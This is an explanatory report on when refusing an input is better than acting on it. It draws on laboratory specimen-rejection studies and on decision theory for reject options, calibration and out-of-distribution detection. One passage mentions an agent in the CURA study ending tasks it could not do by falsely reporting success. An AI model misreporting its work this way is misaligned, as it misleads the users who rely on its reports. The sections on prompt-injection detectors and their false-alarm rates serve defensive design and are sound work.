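Red cells that burst in a blood specimen (haemolysis) raise its potassium reading, so doctors usually repeat the test when a haemolysed specimen gives a high result. The repeat may be unnecessary for some patients. Wilson, Adelman and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department*, studied 66 low-risk adults at two American emergency departments. Each patient's first specimen was haemolysed and had a high potassium reading, but no patient had high potassium on the second test. The median reading fell from 5.8 to 3.9 millimoles per litre, and the median time between the two draws was 145 minutes.

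Wilson and colleagues selected the 66 from 399 cases in which doctors had repeated the test on adults without marked kidney disease. They excluded 162 for age, 106 because the second test came more than 12 hours later and 30 because of duplicate records. They also excluded 11 patients who took drugs that raise potassium, two with blood cancers and 22 who had received treatment to lower potassium before the second test. The last exclusion was necessary because treatment would have made a truly high level look normal, but it may have removed some of the patients whose doctors were most worried.

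With no cases among 66 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 6%, so the true rate could be as high as one in 17. High potassium can stop the heart. Wilson and colleagues write in their discussion that such patients have "no risk" of truly high potassium, but 66 patients are too few to show that. In their conclusion they write "little to no risk", which is closer to the evidence.

The study also concerns repeat testing rather than specimen rejection. The emergency doctors had the potassium reading and a note that the specimen was haemolysed, and chose to test again. The study did not test what happens when patients are sent home without a repeat, and it excluded 35 other patients whom doctors had discharged that way. Skipping the second test would not always have saved the full 145 minutes, since some patients would have stayed for other reasons.

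The results don't imply that laboratories should trust haemolysed readings either. Among these patients, the first reading had almost no relationship with the second (r² = 0.005). The doctors' patients could be reassured because their risk was low before the test. The most useful rule here would therefore combine the state of the specimen with facts about the patient, which a laboratory can't do if it sees only the tube.

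For clotting tests, the rejection limits themselves may be wrong. *Re-evaluating haemolysis rejection criteria for PT, aPTT, and D-dimer testing* points out that most of the evidence for them comes from specimens that researchers haemolysed artificially, which may behave differently from patients' blood.

### How one rule affects different senders

A laboratory can apply the same rule to everyone and still reject specimens from some places far more often. *Impact of potassium test sample rejections on routine laboratory service, South Africa* (McAlpine and Chale-Matsau, 2023) covers a year of potassium requests at a public laboratory in Pretoria. The laboratory is in an academic hospital and also serves six other hospitals and 264 outpatient clinics. It rejected 29,806 of 197,405 requests (15.1%). The table gives the rejection rate for each type of sender, with the reasons as percentages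 of all requests.

| Sender | Requests | Rejected | Too old | Haemolysed | Labelling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic hospital | 120,687 | 6.4% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.60% |
| Six other hospitals | 41,019 | 23.1% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 0.66% |
| 264 clinics | 35,699 | 35.3% | 20.2% | 12.0% | 0.13% |

The clinics had the highest rejection rate but the lowest rate of labelling errors. More than half of their rejections were for tubes that were too old, and the staff who drew the blood often had little control over how long it took to reach Pretoria. The clinics' labelling may look slightly better than it was, because the laboratory seems to have recorded only one reason per rejection, and some of the old tubes might also have had labelling errors.

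Distance explains only part of the difference. The clinics did worse than the six hospitals, even though they were 30 km away on average and the hospitals 60 km. Those hospitals have small laboratories of their own, which send tests to Pretoria mostly after hours. McAlpine and Chale-Matsau suggest that storage, transport and delays inside the main laboratory all contributed, but they had no records of how the specimens had been stored or moved. Outpatient status alone doesn't explain the clinics' results, since Dündar and colleagues found that the Istanbul hospital's rejection rate was lowest among outpatients, at 0.34%, and highest in the emergency department, at 1.92%.

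Relaxing the age limit would not help the clinics' patients much. Potassium leaks out of red cells as blood ages, so the laboratory would report misleading results instead of none. The one-day limit is already generous, since McAlpine and Chale-Matsau cite French research recommending analysis within four to six hours. Faster transport would help, as would spinning the tubes at the clinic before the journey to separate out the cells.

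McAlpine and Chale-Matsau also propose that the computer automatically cancel potassium requests more than a day old. They estimate that the rejected tests cost the laboratory about $56,000 in the year, at its list price. Automatic cancellation would save some of that, but it would not help a patient who has to travel back to a clinic. The estimate covers only the laboratory's costs because the study couldn't measure costs to patients, clinics or hospitals.

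A high rejection count doesn't always mean that many specimens were bad. *Partitioning All-Cause Pre-Analytical Laboratory Rejections* reviewed 35,476 rejected test orders and classed 43.7% of them as administrative or operational. Any estimate of over-rejection has to exclude these orders.

### Sputum that fails the microscope test

A sputum test requires fluid from the lungs, but patients often cough up saliva with it. Laboratory staff therefore look at the specimen under a microscope before trying to grow bacteria from it. They count white blood cells, which gather at an infection, and squamous epithelial cells, the flat cells that line the mouth. A hospital in Nanjing applied the Murray-Washington criteria by classing sputum as good if it had more than 25 white cells and fewer than 10 squamous cells per field of view, and as unacceptable if it had more than 10 squamous cells per field.

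Guidelines recommend rejecting unacceptable sputum specimens, but a Nanjing hospital cultured them anyway, so its records include results that rejection would have prevented. In *The impact of sputum sample quality on sputum culture results*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) analysed 143,101 specimens from 2015 to 2025, about 60% of which were unacceptable. Organisms grew from 50.87% of the unacceptable specimens and 57.28% of the acceptable ones. Dong and colleagues argue that routine rejection would deprive some patients of their only diagnostic clue, especially elderly or unconscious people who can't cough up a better specimen.

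Following the guideline would have discarded 43,439 specimens that grew something, but how many diagnoses it would have missed is unknown, because nobody reviewed the patients' cases to decide which of them were infected. Bacteria live in healthy mouths, so saliva will often grow organisms whether or not the patient has a lung infection. Bacteria can also settle in the airways without causing disease. The microscope test is meant to show where the fluid came from, so a similar growth rate in the two groups doesn't prove that the test is useless.

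*Candida albicans*, a yeast common in the mouth, grew more often from unacceptable specimens (6.63%) than from acceptable ones (4.97%). *Aspergillus*, a mould that can invade the lungs, grew less often from unacceptable specimens (1.03%) than from acceptable ones (1.70%). It grew most often (2.66%) from lavage fluid, which doctors obtain by washing out part of the lung. A negative culture from poor sputum is therefore weak evidence that the patient has no *Aspergillus* infection.

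But some differences between the two grades of sputum were small. *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which can cause pneumonia, grew from 7.18% of unacceptable specimens and 8.83% of acceptable ones.

Acceptable sputum could also mislead doctors about treatment. In unacceptable sputum, 71% of *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria resisted the antibiotic oxacillin, compared with 69% in acceptable sputum and 39% in lavage fluid. A doctor relying on either grade of sputum might choose a stronger drug than the patient needs. The lavage fluid came from other patients, who may have differed in other ways, but the microscope test did little to narrow the gap.

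Given these results, a laboratory has good reason to ask for better sputum if the patient can produce it. Otherwise, culturing the poor specimen and attaching a warning seems better than discarding it. Dong and colleagues recommend interpreting results from such cultures cautiously and in context, much as other laboratories treat spinal fluid that can't be collected again.

### A hospital that rejected more than half

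Laboratories can also do harm by testing too much. *Improving the culture surrounding tracheal aspirates in mechanically ventilated children* (Jelic, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes a children's hospital in Colorado where staff suction fluid from the windpipes of children on ventilators to look for infection. These airways usually contain bacteria anyway, so a positive culture may lead doctors to start antibiotics that the child doesn't need.

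The hospital used to culture every specimen. Before changing that, a team reviewed which microscope findings had led to an "actionable" culture, meaning one in which one or two organisms predominated. Three or more organisms usually indicate ordinary throat bacteria. Only 5% of specimens with no organisms visible under the microscope grew a pure culture of a respiratory pathogen, while 98% of those with three or more kinds visible grew mixed throat bacteria.

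From April 2023 the laboratory stopped culturing specimens in both groups, as well as those with many epithelial cells. It left white cells out of the criteria because they had not predicted growth, and because requiring them would have rejected specimens from children whose illness or treatment leaves them with too few white cells.

The laboratory gave a reason for each rejection, and the doctor could phone within 48 hours to have the specimen cultured anyway. Over 11 months it rejected 539 of 937 specimens. Doctors asked for cultures of 32 of those, and six grew one or two predominant organisms. The median monthly share of cultures with an actionable result rose from 39.8% to 62.5%. Cultures fell from 7.7 to 2.4 per 100 days of ventilation, a reduction Jelic and colleagues value at about $178,000 a year.

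The rise in the actionable share sounds better than it is, because removing low-yield cultures from the denominator raises the percentage even if the laboratory finds nothing new. As a proportion of specimens *collected*, actionable cultures fell from 38.9% (1,634 of 4,206) before the change to 26.7% (250 of 937, including the six overrides) afterwards. At the old rate, 937 specimens would have produced about 364 actionable cultures.

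The difference of 114 is not a count of missed infections, because specimens with three or more kinds of organism had risen from 15.5% to 26.3% of the total, and even a single predominant organism can be harmless. Still, the hospital may have lost more useful results than its figure of 62.5% indicates.

The overrides aren't a reliable guide to how many rejected specimens contained actionable results, because doctors chose which rejections to challenge. They probably phoned about the children they were most worried about, so the other 507 specimens may have had a lower rate of actionable results than six in 32. Yet 30 of the 32 had shown three or more kinds of organism, and at least four of those 30 grew only one or two predominant ones. Based on the earlier review, the expected number was about one at most. Either the doctors chose well or the review underestimated what the rule would discard.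 Only two specimens without visible organisms were cultured under the override, too few to judge that group. Culturing a random sample of rejected specimens would give a much better estimate.

Other changes can also affect a before-and-after comparison. Doctors had begun sending fewer specimens before the rule started, probably because the hospital had been teaching them about it. Recorded cases of tracheitis, an infection of the windpipe, fell from 6.5 to 2.0 per 100 ventilator days, but a hospital that takes fewer cultures may simply diagnose fewer infections. Median time on a ventilator in the paediatric intensive care unit didn't change significantly, which is somewhat reassuring, though the median might not reflect harm to a few children. Jelic and colleagues are still studying whether the rule reduced antibiotic use.

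### Refusing a test because of the request

For eight days, a laboratory in Lancashire, England, rejected swabs from surface wounds if the request gave no sign of infection, with exceptions for groups such as children and burns patients. Goolden and Shorten (2025), in *Diagnostic stewardship*, report that the laboratory first rejected 155 swabs, then processed 26 of them after clinicians got in touch. The researchers found no documented change in care for 22 of the 26 and couldn't open the records for the other four. One team asked about 13 rejected swabs from the metal pins in a patient's external frame. One pin was possibly infected, but nobody knew which swab had come from it.

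The laboratory never processed the other 129. Goolden and Shorten take the lack of follow-up as evidence that many swabs were unnecessary, but acknowledge that some clinicians may have been too busy to respond. A properly taken swab from an infected wound can also arrive with poor clinical details on its form. Checking each request took a trained person one or two minutes, so Goolden and Shorten suggest asking the questions when the clinician orders the test.

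*Impact of new guidelines for microbiological sampling on antibiotic prescribing patterns* (Christensen, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule for family doctors that took effect in North Denmark in April 2024. The laboratory now cultures their swabs from wounds, skin, eyes, ears and throats only if the infection has come back or treatment has failed. Samples fell by 66.4% in a year, from 31,931 to 10,695. Rejections rose from 114 to 1,554, but fell to 49 in the last month as doctors learned what the laboratory would accept. The rejection count misses most of the rule's effect because doctors took fewer swabs.

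Christensen and colleagues had worried that doctors without test results would prescribe more antibiotics. Prescriptions fell by 2.4%, but they fell slightly more in a neighbouring region without the rule, so the rule probably didn't cause the fall. The figures cover antibiotics for every kind of infection, so they might not show a small increase for the infections concerned. The researchers didn't measure whether patients recovered more slowly. They also couldn't check the doctors' answers on the electronic form, and some doctors may have ticked "yes" just to get a culture.

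## When is refusing better than acting?

Refusing an input is better than acting on it when refusing does less harm, on average, than the mistakes it prevents. A hospital in Nanjing cultured sputum that guidelines would have rejected, while one in Colorado stopped culturing more than half of its windpipe specimens, and either choice could be right by this standard. Decision theory can express the standard as a threshold for refusing if someone can estimate how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

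### Chow's rule

C. Chow derived the basic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose software sorts an insurer's incoming pages into invoices, claim forms and letters, and gives one page probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label, and *d* for refusing to label the page. The label "invoice" would be wrong with probability 0.3, so its expected penalty is 0.3. The software should refuse if *d* is less than 0.3.

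The same comparison works for any page. If the most probable class has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average and refusing costs *d*. Refusing is cheaper when 1 − *p* > *d*, which gives the rule:

refuse when *p* < 1 − *d*.

With only two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the software should never refuse if a refusal is more than half as bad as an error.

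The software's estimate of *p* only needs to fall on the correct side of the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a refusal has a penalty of 0.2, so the software answers whenever the probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors near the threshold can change the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

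The penalty for refusing can also vary by input, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Munson Healthcare similarly makes exceptions for irretrievable specimens, such as spinal fluid.

### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

A gate has to choose between accepting and refusing, and its two possible mistakes rarely do equal harm. Let *p* now be the probability that a document is bad, *L* the loss from accepting a bad document, and *C* the cost of refusing a good one. Accepting the document costs *pL* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the gate should

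refuse when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives this threshold and points out that a bank can rationally decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one and annoying the customer, earns 2% on each legitimate payment it approves, and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one it approves. For a $5,000 payment, *C* is $120 (the $20 plus $100 in lost earnings) and *L* is $5,020, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes 2.3%. For a $50 payment, the threshold is 23%.

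Each cost is the difference between two outcomes. *L* is how much worse off the insurer is if it accepts a bad document than if it refuses it, including anything it would have gained by catching the fraud. *L* depends on what the agent can do. A forged invoice does little damage if the agent only files documents, so it could be better for that agent to accept the invoice and for an agent that makes payments to refuse it.

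Few measured costs are available, but *CURA* (2026) reports some for an agent that operates a computer. Its gate refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the feasible ones. Each of the seven impossible tasks it missed cost 2.8 times as much as an average task and ended with the agent wrongly reporting success. These costs cover only running the agent, and a user who relied on a false report could lose much more.

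### When bad documents are rare

In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives a million documents, of which 100 carry injections. Its detector catches 72% of injections and has a 1% false-positive rate, so it raises 72 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900). The probability that a flagged document carries an injection is therefore 72 / 10,071, or about 0.7%.

Whether the insurer should refuse a document with a 0.7% chance of being bad depends on how much it loses from each kind of mistake. Suppose it loses 5 by refusing a good document, and compare two possible losses from accepting a bad one.

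| | *L* = 995 | *L* = 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for refusing, *C* / (*C* + *L*) | 0.5% | 5% |
| Probability that a flagged document is bad | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Loss prevented by refusing 72 bad documents | 71,640 | 6,840 |
| Cost of refusing 9,999 good documents | 49,995 | 49,995 |
| Cheaper choice for flagged documents | Refuse | Accept |

With the larger loss, refusing every flagged document is right even though more than 99% of them are harmless. With the smaller loss, the insurer would do better to switch the detector off or use a cheaper response than refusal.

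The result also depends heavily on the detection rate. The assumed 72% is close to what Liu measured for a detector called Prismor on one set of agent tasks, but Prismor caught only 15.2% of injections on another set. At that lower rate, a flagged document would have about a 0.15% chance of being bad, and refusing it would be wrong in both columns.

Odds make the calculation easier to see. If *b* is the base rate,

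odds that a flagged document is bad = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (detection rate / false-positive rate).

The gate should refuse flagged documents when these odds exceed *C* / *L*. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds by 72, from 1:9,999 to 72:9,999.

The share of a defence's interventions that are justified has the false-positive rate in its denominator, so reducing that rate usually raises the share more than catching the last few attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, 8.3% of the defence's interventions are justified. Reducing wrongful interruptions to 0.1% raises that share to 47.4%, while stopping every attack would raise it only to 9.1%.

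Intrusion detection has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be as low as about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine.

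Test sets can make a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be in real use, because they usually contain a much higher share of bad inputs than real traffic does. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that when one input in ten is an injection, 89.3% of one detector's flags and 81.3% of another's would be correct. When one input in a thousand is an injection, those figures fall to 7.0% and 3.8%.

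Language models that check for false citations have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of citations were false, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. Flags placed at random would be correct 2% of the time.

A check can be useful even when a low share of its flags are correct, as the column for *L* = 995 shows. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same point, noting that more false alarms can be justified for a phone call before a high-value transfer than for blocking routine calls. Checking only at such moments can also raise the base rate among the cases checked. An insurer could therefore run its strictest test on documents that ask for a change of bank account and skip it for letters that only confirm an appointment.

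### How errors add up over a task

When an agent reads 20 documents for a task, the gate can raise a false alarm on any of them. If each harmless document has a 1% chance of triggering one and the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarm is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the gate blocks about 18% of harmless tasks. Keeping that figure at 1% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 2,000 documents.

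A detector's false alarms aren't always independent. The harmless tasks in Liu's AgentDojo test averaged about 3.5 tool outputs each. The detector ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of outputs and would have blocked 12.4% of tasks, close to the 11.7% expected if errors were independent. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of outputs and would have blocked 53.6% of tasks, well below the roughly 74% expected under independence. Its false alarms may have clustered in the same tasks. Differences in task length would also lower the figure somewhat.

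Running several checks on one input has a similar effect. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tests 23 rules, any of which can interrupt a coding agent's action. If each rule had a 1% false-positive rate and its errors were independent of the others', the rules would together interrupt about 21% of harmless actions. The study counts how many harmless actions trigger at least one rule because the average rate per rule would not show this total.

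Repetition also helps an attacker. If a detector has an independent 72% chance of catching each injection, an attacker who plants five has an 81% chance of getting at least one through. The chance is lower if all five use the same wording, because a detector that catches one will probably catch the rest.

### Coverage and selective risk

Organisations often can't state *C* and *L* in the same units, as when one mistake loses money and the other harms a patient's health. They can instead limit how often the system may be wrong when it answers. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate among those answers. If an agent reads the totals on 800 of 1,000 invoices and gets 16 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%.

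Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three goals: minimising the total loss from errors and refusals, answering as much as possible within a limit on selective risk, and making as few errors as possible at a required coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule. The system estimates the expected loss for each input, then answers if it is below a threshold that depends on the goal and refuses if it is above.

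Selective risk is misleading without coverage. An agent that correctly reads one perfectly printed invoice and refuses the other 999 has a selective risk of zero. Even together, selective risk and coverage don't show how many of the refused invoices the agent would have read correctly.

A simple error rate is also a poor target when the harm is rare and severe. In the example with a million documents, accepting everything gives an error rate of 0.01%, which looks excellent, and the gate lowers it to 0.003%. Franc and colleagues define selective risk more generally as the average loss on accepted inputs. Under that definition, an injection with a loss of 995 raises the risk much more than a misread date does.

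### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to refuse. *Ambiguity rejection* applies when the model can't separate the possible answers, perhaps because the same evidence fits more than one. A smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, and training on more smudged digits won't reveal which one the claimant wrote. *Novelty rejection* applies when the input is unlike anything in the training data, like the untested tax form. Causes of novelty include gaps in the training data, broken sensors, gradual changes in the inputs, and inputs designed to mislead the model.

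Chow's rule rejects ambiguous documents but can miss documents of a new type. A sorter trained only on invoices, claim forms and letters has to divide its probability among those three, so it may label a tax form an invoice with a probability of 0.99. The rule would then accept the label, because it assumes that the sorter's probabilities are correct.

The kinds of input a system can refuse depend partly on where the check is placed. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a separate filter in front of the model can save computation and works with any model, but developers typically use it only to reject novel inputs because it has no information about where the model performs poorly. A check that uses the model's output can detect ambiguous inputs, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of the model's confidence score.

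### Sending the case to a person

Passing a document to a person is often better than either accepting or refusing it, but people make mistakes too. Suppose a review costs *h*, the reviewer lets through a share *m* of bad documents and wrongly refuses a share *r* of good ones. The expected cost of sending a document to the reviewer is

*h* + *p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *C*.

For a flagged document from the earlier example, with *C* = 5 and *L* = 995, the expected loss is 7.1 if the system accepts it and 5.0 if it refuses. If we also assume that a review adds 1 to the loss, and that the reviewer misses 20% of bad documents and refuses 2% of good ones, review is the best option, with an expected loss of 2.5. If the reviewer misses 80% of bad documents, the expected loss from review rises to 6.8, and refusing outright is better. Review is better than refusing only if the reviewer misses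 less than about 54% of bad documents.

A reviewer could reach such a rate because so few alarms are genuine. In the example, more than 130 of every 140 flagged documents are harmless, and someone who clears them all day may stop looking closely. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore alarms for this reason, even with time to investigate them all, but he did not test this. He also mentions a belief among security specialists that intruders should defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when false alarms have made the guards careless.

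*Learning to defer* means training a system to decide which cases to hand over, taking into account how well the recipient handles them. The model's uncertainty isn't enough to decide this. If an invoice is too blurred for the model to read, it may also be too blurred for a claims handler, in which case the insurer should ask for a new photograph.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) study a related choice in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. Before answering, a model decides whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger AI system. Models not trained to make this decision tended to overestimate themselves. One trained version of Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem. Another version, trained by rewarding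 correct decisions, got 87.8% of them right. An insurer that checks only how many claims its agent refers to staff could similarly miss that the agent is referring the wrong ones.

### Setting a threshold from past documents

All these rules need probabilities, but many models produce only a score that ranks inputs by confidence. Developers can still choose a threshold by testing the system on a *calibration set*, which contains inputs with known answers that they kept out of training. The obvious method is to pick the loosest threshold with an acceptable error rate on this set, but if the set is small, that error rate can be low by chance.

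Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for luck by using an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. Their method, called CIC, has four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration answers it would accept and the errors among them.
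3. Calculate an error rate that the true rate is unlikely to exceed.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that upper bound below the target. If none does, report that the target is unattainable.

The simpler of the two bounds, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(1/γ) / 2*n*) to the observed error rate, where *n* is the number of accepted answers and γ is the permitted chance that the bound is too low. If a threshold accepts answers for 500 calibration documents and 10 of those answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%. With γ = 5%, the Hoeffding bound is 7.5%. The other bound, Clopper and Pearson's, uses the exact binomial distribution and gives about 3.4%.

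Trying many thresholds creates more chances for a lucky result, so the strict version of CIC divides the permitted chance of failure among them. With 20 candidates, γ falls to 0.25% and the Clopper–Pearson bound rises to about 4.5%. The insurer could still certify a 5% limit, but not a 4% one. Even with one threshold, certifying an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 accepted documents with no errors.

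Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven language models and two sets of questions, splitting the data at random 100 times. When Qwen2.5-14B answered every common-sense question, it got 16.8% wrong. With a 5% error target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, it answered 66.1% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. For a weaker model, Vicuna-7B, no split produced a threshold that met the 5% target.

With Vicuna-13B, 14 splits produced a threshold for that target, but the average error rate on the test questions was 5.5%. Luck may explain this, because only unusually favourable calibration sets would have passed. CIC's guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all runs, including those that return none, so it can hold even if most of the thresholds it returns are bad. The experiments also tested every observed score as a threshold without dividing γ, which the main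 proof doesn't cover.

*Conformal prediction* offers a different guarantee. It produces a set of labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen level. For each class, the system measures how strange a new document would be if it belonged to that class, and compares the result with calibration documents from the class. If only 2 of 99 ordinary invoices look at least as strange as a new one, the *p-value* for "ordinary" is 3 / 100, or 3%, because the new document is counted too. The system keeps every label whose p-value is above ε.

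*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses these sets to decide when to refuse. With two possible labels, such as "safe" and "bad", a set with one label is a decision. The system refuses if the set contains both labels, which signals ambiguity, or neither, which signals novelty.

The error rate among the decisions is not ε. An empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels is always right, so

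ε = share of empty sets + (share of single labels × their error rate).

If ε is 5%, 1% of sets are empty and 60% contain one label, the error rate among the single labels is (5% − 1%) / 60%, or 6.7%. An insurer that promised its customers a 5% error rate on these labels would break that promise. It can estimate the correct rate without knowing the true labels by counting the sets of each size.

The gate needs another adjustment when attacks are rare. If one document in 10,000 carries an injection, a gate can label every document "safe" and be right 99.99% of the time. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe Mondrian conformal prediction, which provides a separate guarantee for each category. It would limit the share of injected documents that the gate wrongly clears, but the insurer would need enough injected documents to calibrate it.

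### When documents change or an attacker chooses them

CIC and conformal prediction both assume *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration and new documents is equally likely. The assumption fails if documents drift over time, for instance when a repair firm redesigns its invoices or claimants start sending AI-generated photographs.

Drift is easiest to correct when only the base rate changes. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability from the old base rate to the new one, as long as good and bad documents each look the same as before. Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of harmless and injected documents, and it gives a new document a 99% chance of carrying an injection, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one document in 10,000 carries an injection, the odds shrink to 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. A gate that used the unadjusted 99% would refuse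 far too readily.

No such formula is available when the documents change. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, calibrated a language model's confidence filter on one set of factual questions and applied it unchanged to another. The error rate among released answers rose from 23.0% to 63.6%, even though the filter released only about half as large a share of answers. Automatic marking probably inflated both rates, since a human reviewer accepted some answers it had marked wrong. The practical remedy is to keep collecting labelled examples from recent traffic and recalibrate.

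Recalibration offers less protection against attackers, who can reword a document until it passes the new threshold.

*Minimax* reasoning means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without estimating the probability of an attack. It is far too cautious when applied to single documents. With *C* = 5 and *L* = 995, the worst outcome of accepting a document is always worse than the worst outcome of refusing it, so the insurer would refuse every claim.

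In a less extreme version, the attacker can defeat the detector completely but can't change everything else. The insurer must then either accept or refuse all unflagged documents. Accepting them is better on average if the share that carry attacks is below *C* / (*C* + *L*), which is one in 200 when *L* is 995 and one in 20 when *L* is 95. The insurer can't treat the share of attacks as fixed, because an attacker can raise it by sending more documents, but it can limit how many it accepts from each sender. It has more control over *L*, which it can reduce by capping the agent's payments in ordinary code.

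## Can a system tell that a document is outside what it was built for?

Software can often recognise that a blurred invoice is unreadable, but it has much more trouble recognising that a sharp, genuine tax form is of a type it hasn't been tested on. Fixed rules can detect most unreadable documents and some untested types. To detect the rest, developers rely on scores calculated from a trained model, but in tests on documents these scores have missed a large share of the cases they should have caught.

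### Fixed rules

An insurer can check some properties of a document before any language model reads it. The table shows how six such checks apply to the blurred invoice and the unfamiliar tax form.

| Check | Blurred invoice | Unfamiliar tax form |
|---|---|---|
| File type | Passes | Passes |
| Language | Passes if enough words survive | Passes |
| Page count | Passes | Fails only if the form is unusually long |
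| Required fields | Fails if the total is missing, but passes if the software guesses "£840" | Fails if the insurer requires something only invoices have |
| Legibility of the image | Fails | Passes |
| Text-recognition confidence | Probably fails | Passes |

Only the required-fields check is likely to stop the tax form, and it has to include a field specific to invoices, such as an invoice number. Names, dates and amounts appear on both kinds of document.

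Legibility depends on the image the model receives, which may be smaller than the one the claimant sent. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes an audit of 1,475 pages used to test document-reading software. Shrinking each page to 1,024 pixels on its longest side would have left 492 of them narrower than 512 pixels. Two people inspected those pages at full resolution, and 83 recaptured images were identified as unreadable. Some had lost fine print, including emergency contacts and a high-voltage warning. A gate that refused all 492 pages would have turned away about five readable pages for each unreadable one, although some of the readable pages might have become illegible if software had shrunk them.

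Other software grades image quality directly. For *DocIQ* (2025), Ma, Huang and colleagues had 15 people rate each image for overall quality, sharpness and colour, then trained a model to predict the ratings. *Q-Doc* (2025) tests prompts that ask a multimodal model (one that accepts images as well as text) for a one-word grade from "excellent" to "bad". A single grade for a whole page can miss an important fault, such as a blurred total on an otherwise sharp invoice. The benchmark in *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) is closer to what an insurer needs because it marks, pixel by pixel, which text is still reliable on degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions.

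Confidence scores may be less useful when a vision-language model, which generates text from an image, does the reading. Such a model combines what is visible with what usually comes next in the language. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that on badly damaged pages this can lead the model to produce fluent text that isn't on the page.

An insurer could also run two text-recognition programs and compare the results. Larson and Leach did this in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), using Amazon's Textract and the open-source Tesseract on 400,000 scanned pages. The programs shared about 87% of their words on a typical letter but only 9% on a typical handwritten page. On a typical news article, their outputs differed by 71% when compared character by character, partly because the programs read the text in a different order, so disagreement doesn't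 always mean that a page is illegible. Textract found no text on 15,979 pages and Tesseract found none on 13,833, but only 4,253 pages were empty for both. A rule that refuses empty pages would therefore refuse mostly different pages depending on which program the insurer used.

### Scores from a trained classifier

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* if it differs in source or kind from the training data. Most detectors calculate a score from the internal numbers of a classifier trained only on in-scope documents.

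The insurer's sorter was trained only on invoices, claim forms and letters. It produces three raw scores for each page, called *logits*. Suppose an invoice gets 12, 7 and 6, and the tax form gets 6, 1 and 0.

The simplest detector uses the highest class probability. The softmax function converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

probability of class *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

For the tax form, this gives "invoice" a probability of 403.4 / 407.2, or 99.1%. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both pages, so the genuine invoice also gets 99.1% and no threshold on this score could separate them.

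The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax discards:

energy = log Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

The invoice scores 12.0 and the tax form 6.0, so a gate that refuses anything below 9 would stop the tax form. This works only if unfamiliar documents produce smaller logits.

A third score measures distance from the training examples. Just before calculating the logits, the network represents each page as a list of numbers called *features*. The detector finds the average features μ of each class and calculates how far the new page's features *h* are from each average, using the Mahalanobis distance:

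squared distance = (*h* − μ) Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)ᵀ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Suppose invoices average 2 on one feature, with a variance of 4, and 5 on another, with a variance of 0.25, and the two features vary independently. A page with values of 4 and 6 has a squared distance of 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 5. The second feature contributes most of that distance, although its difference from the average is smaller, because invoices vary little on it. The gate rejects the page if the nearest class is too far away.

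### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

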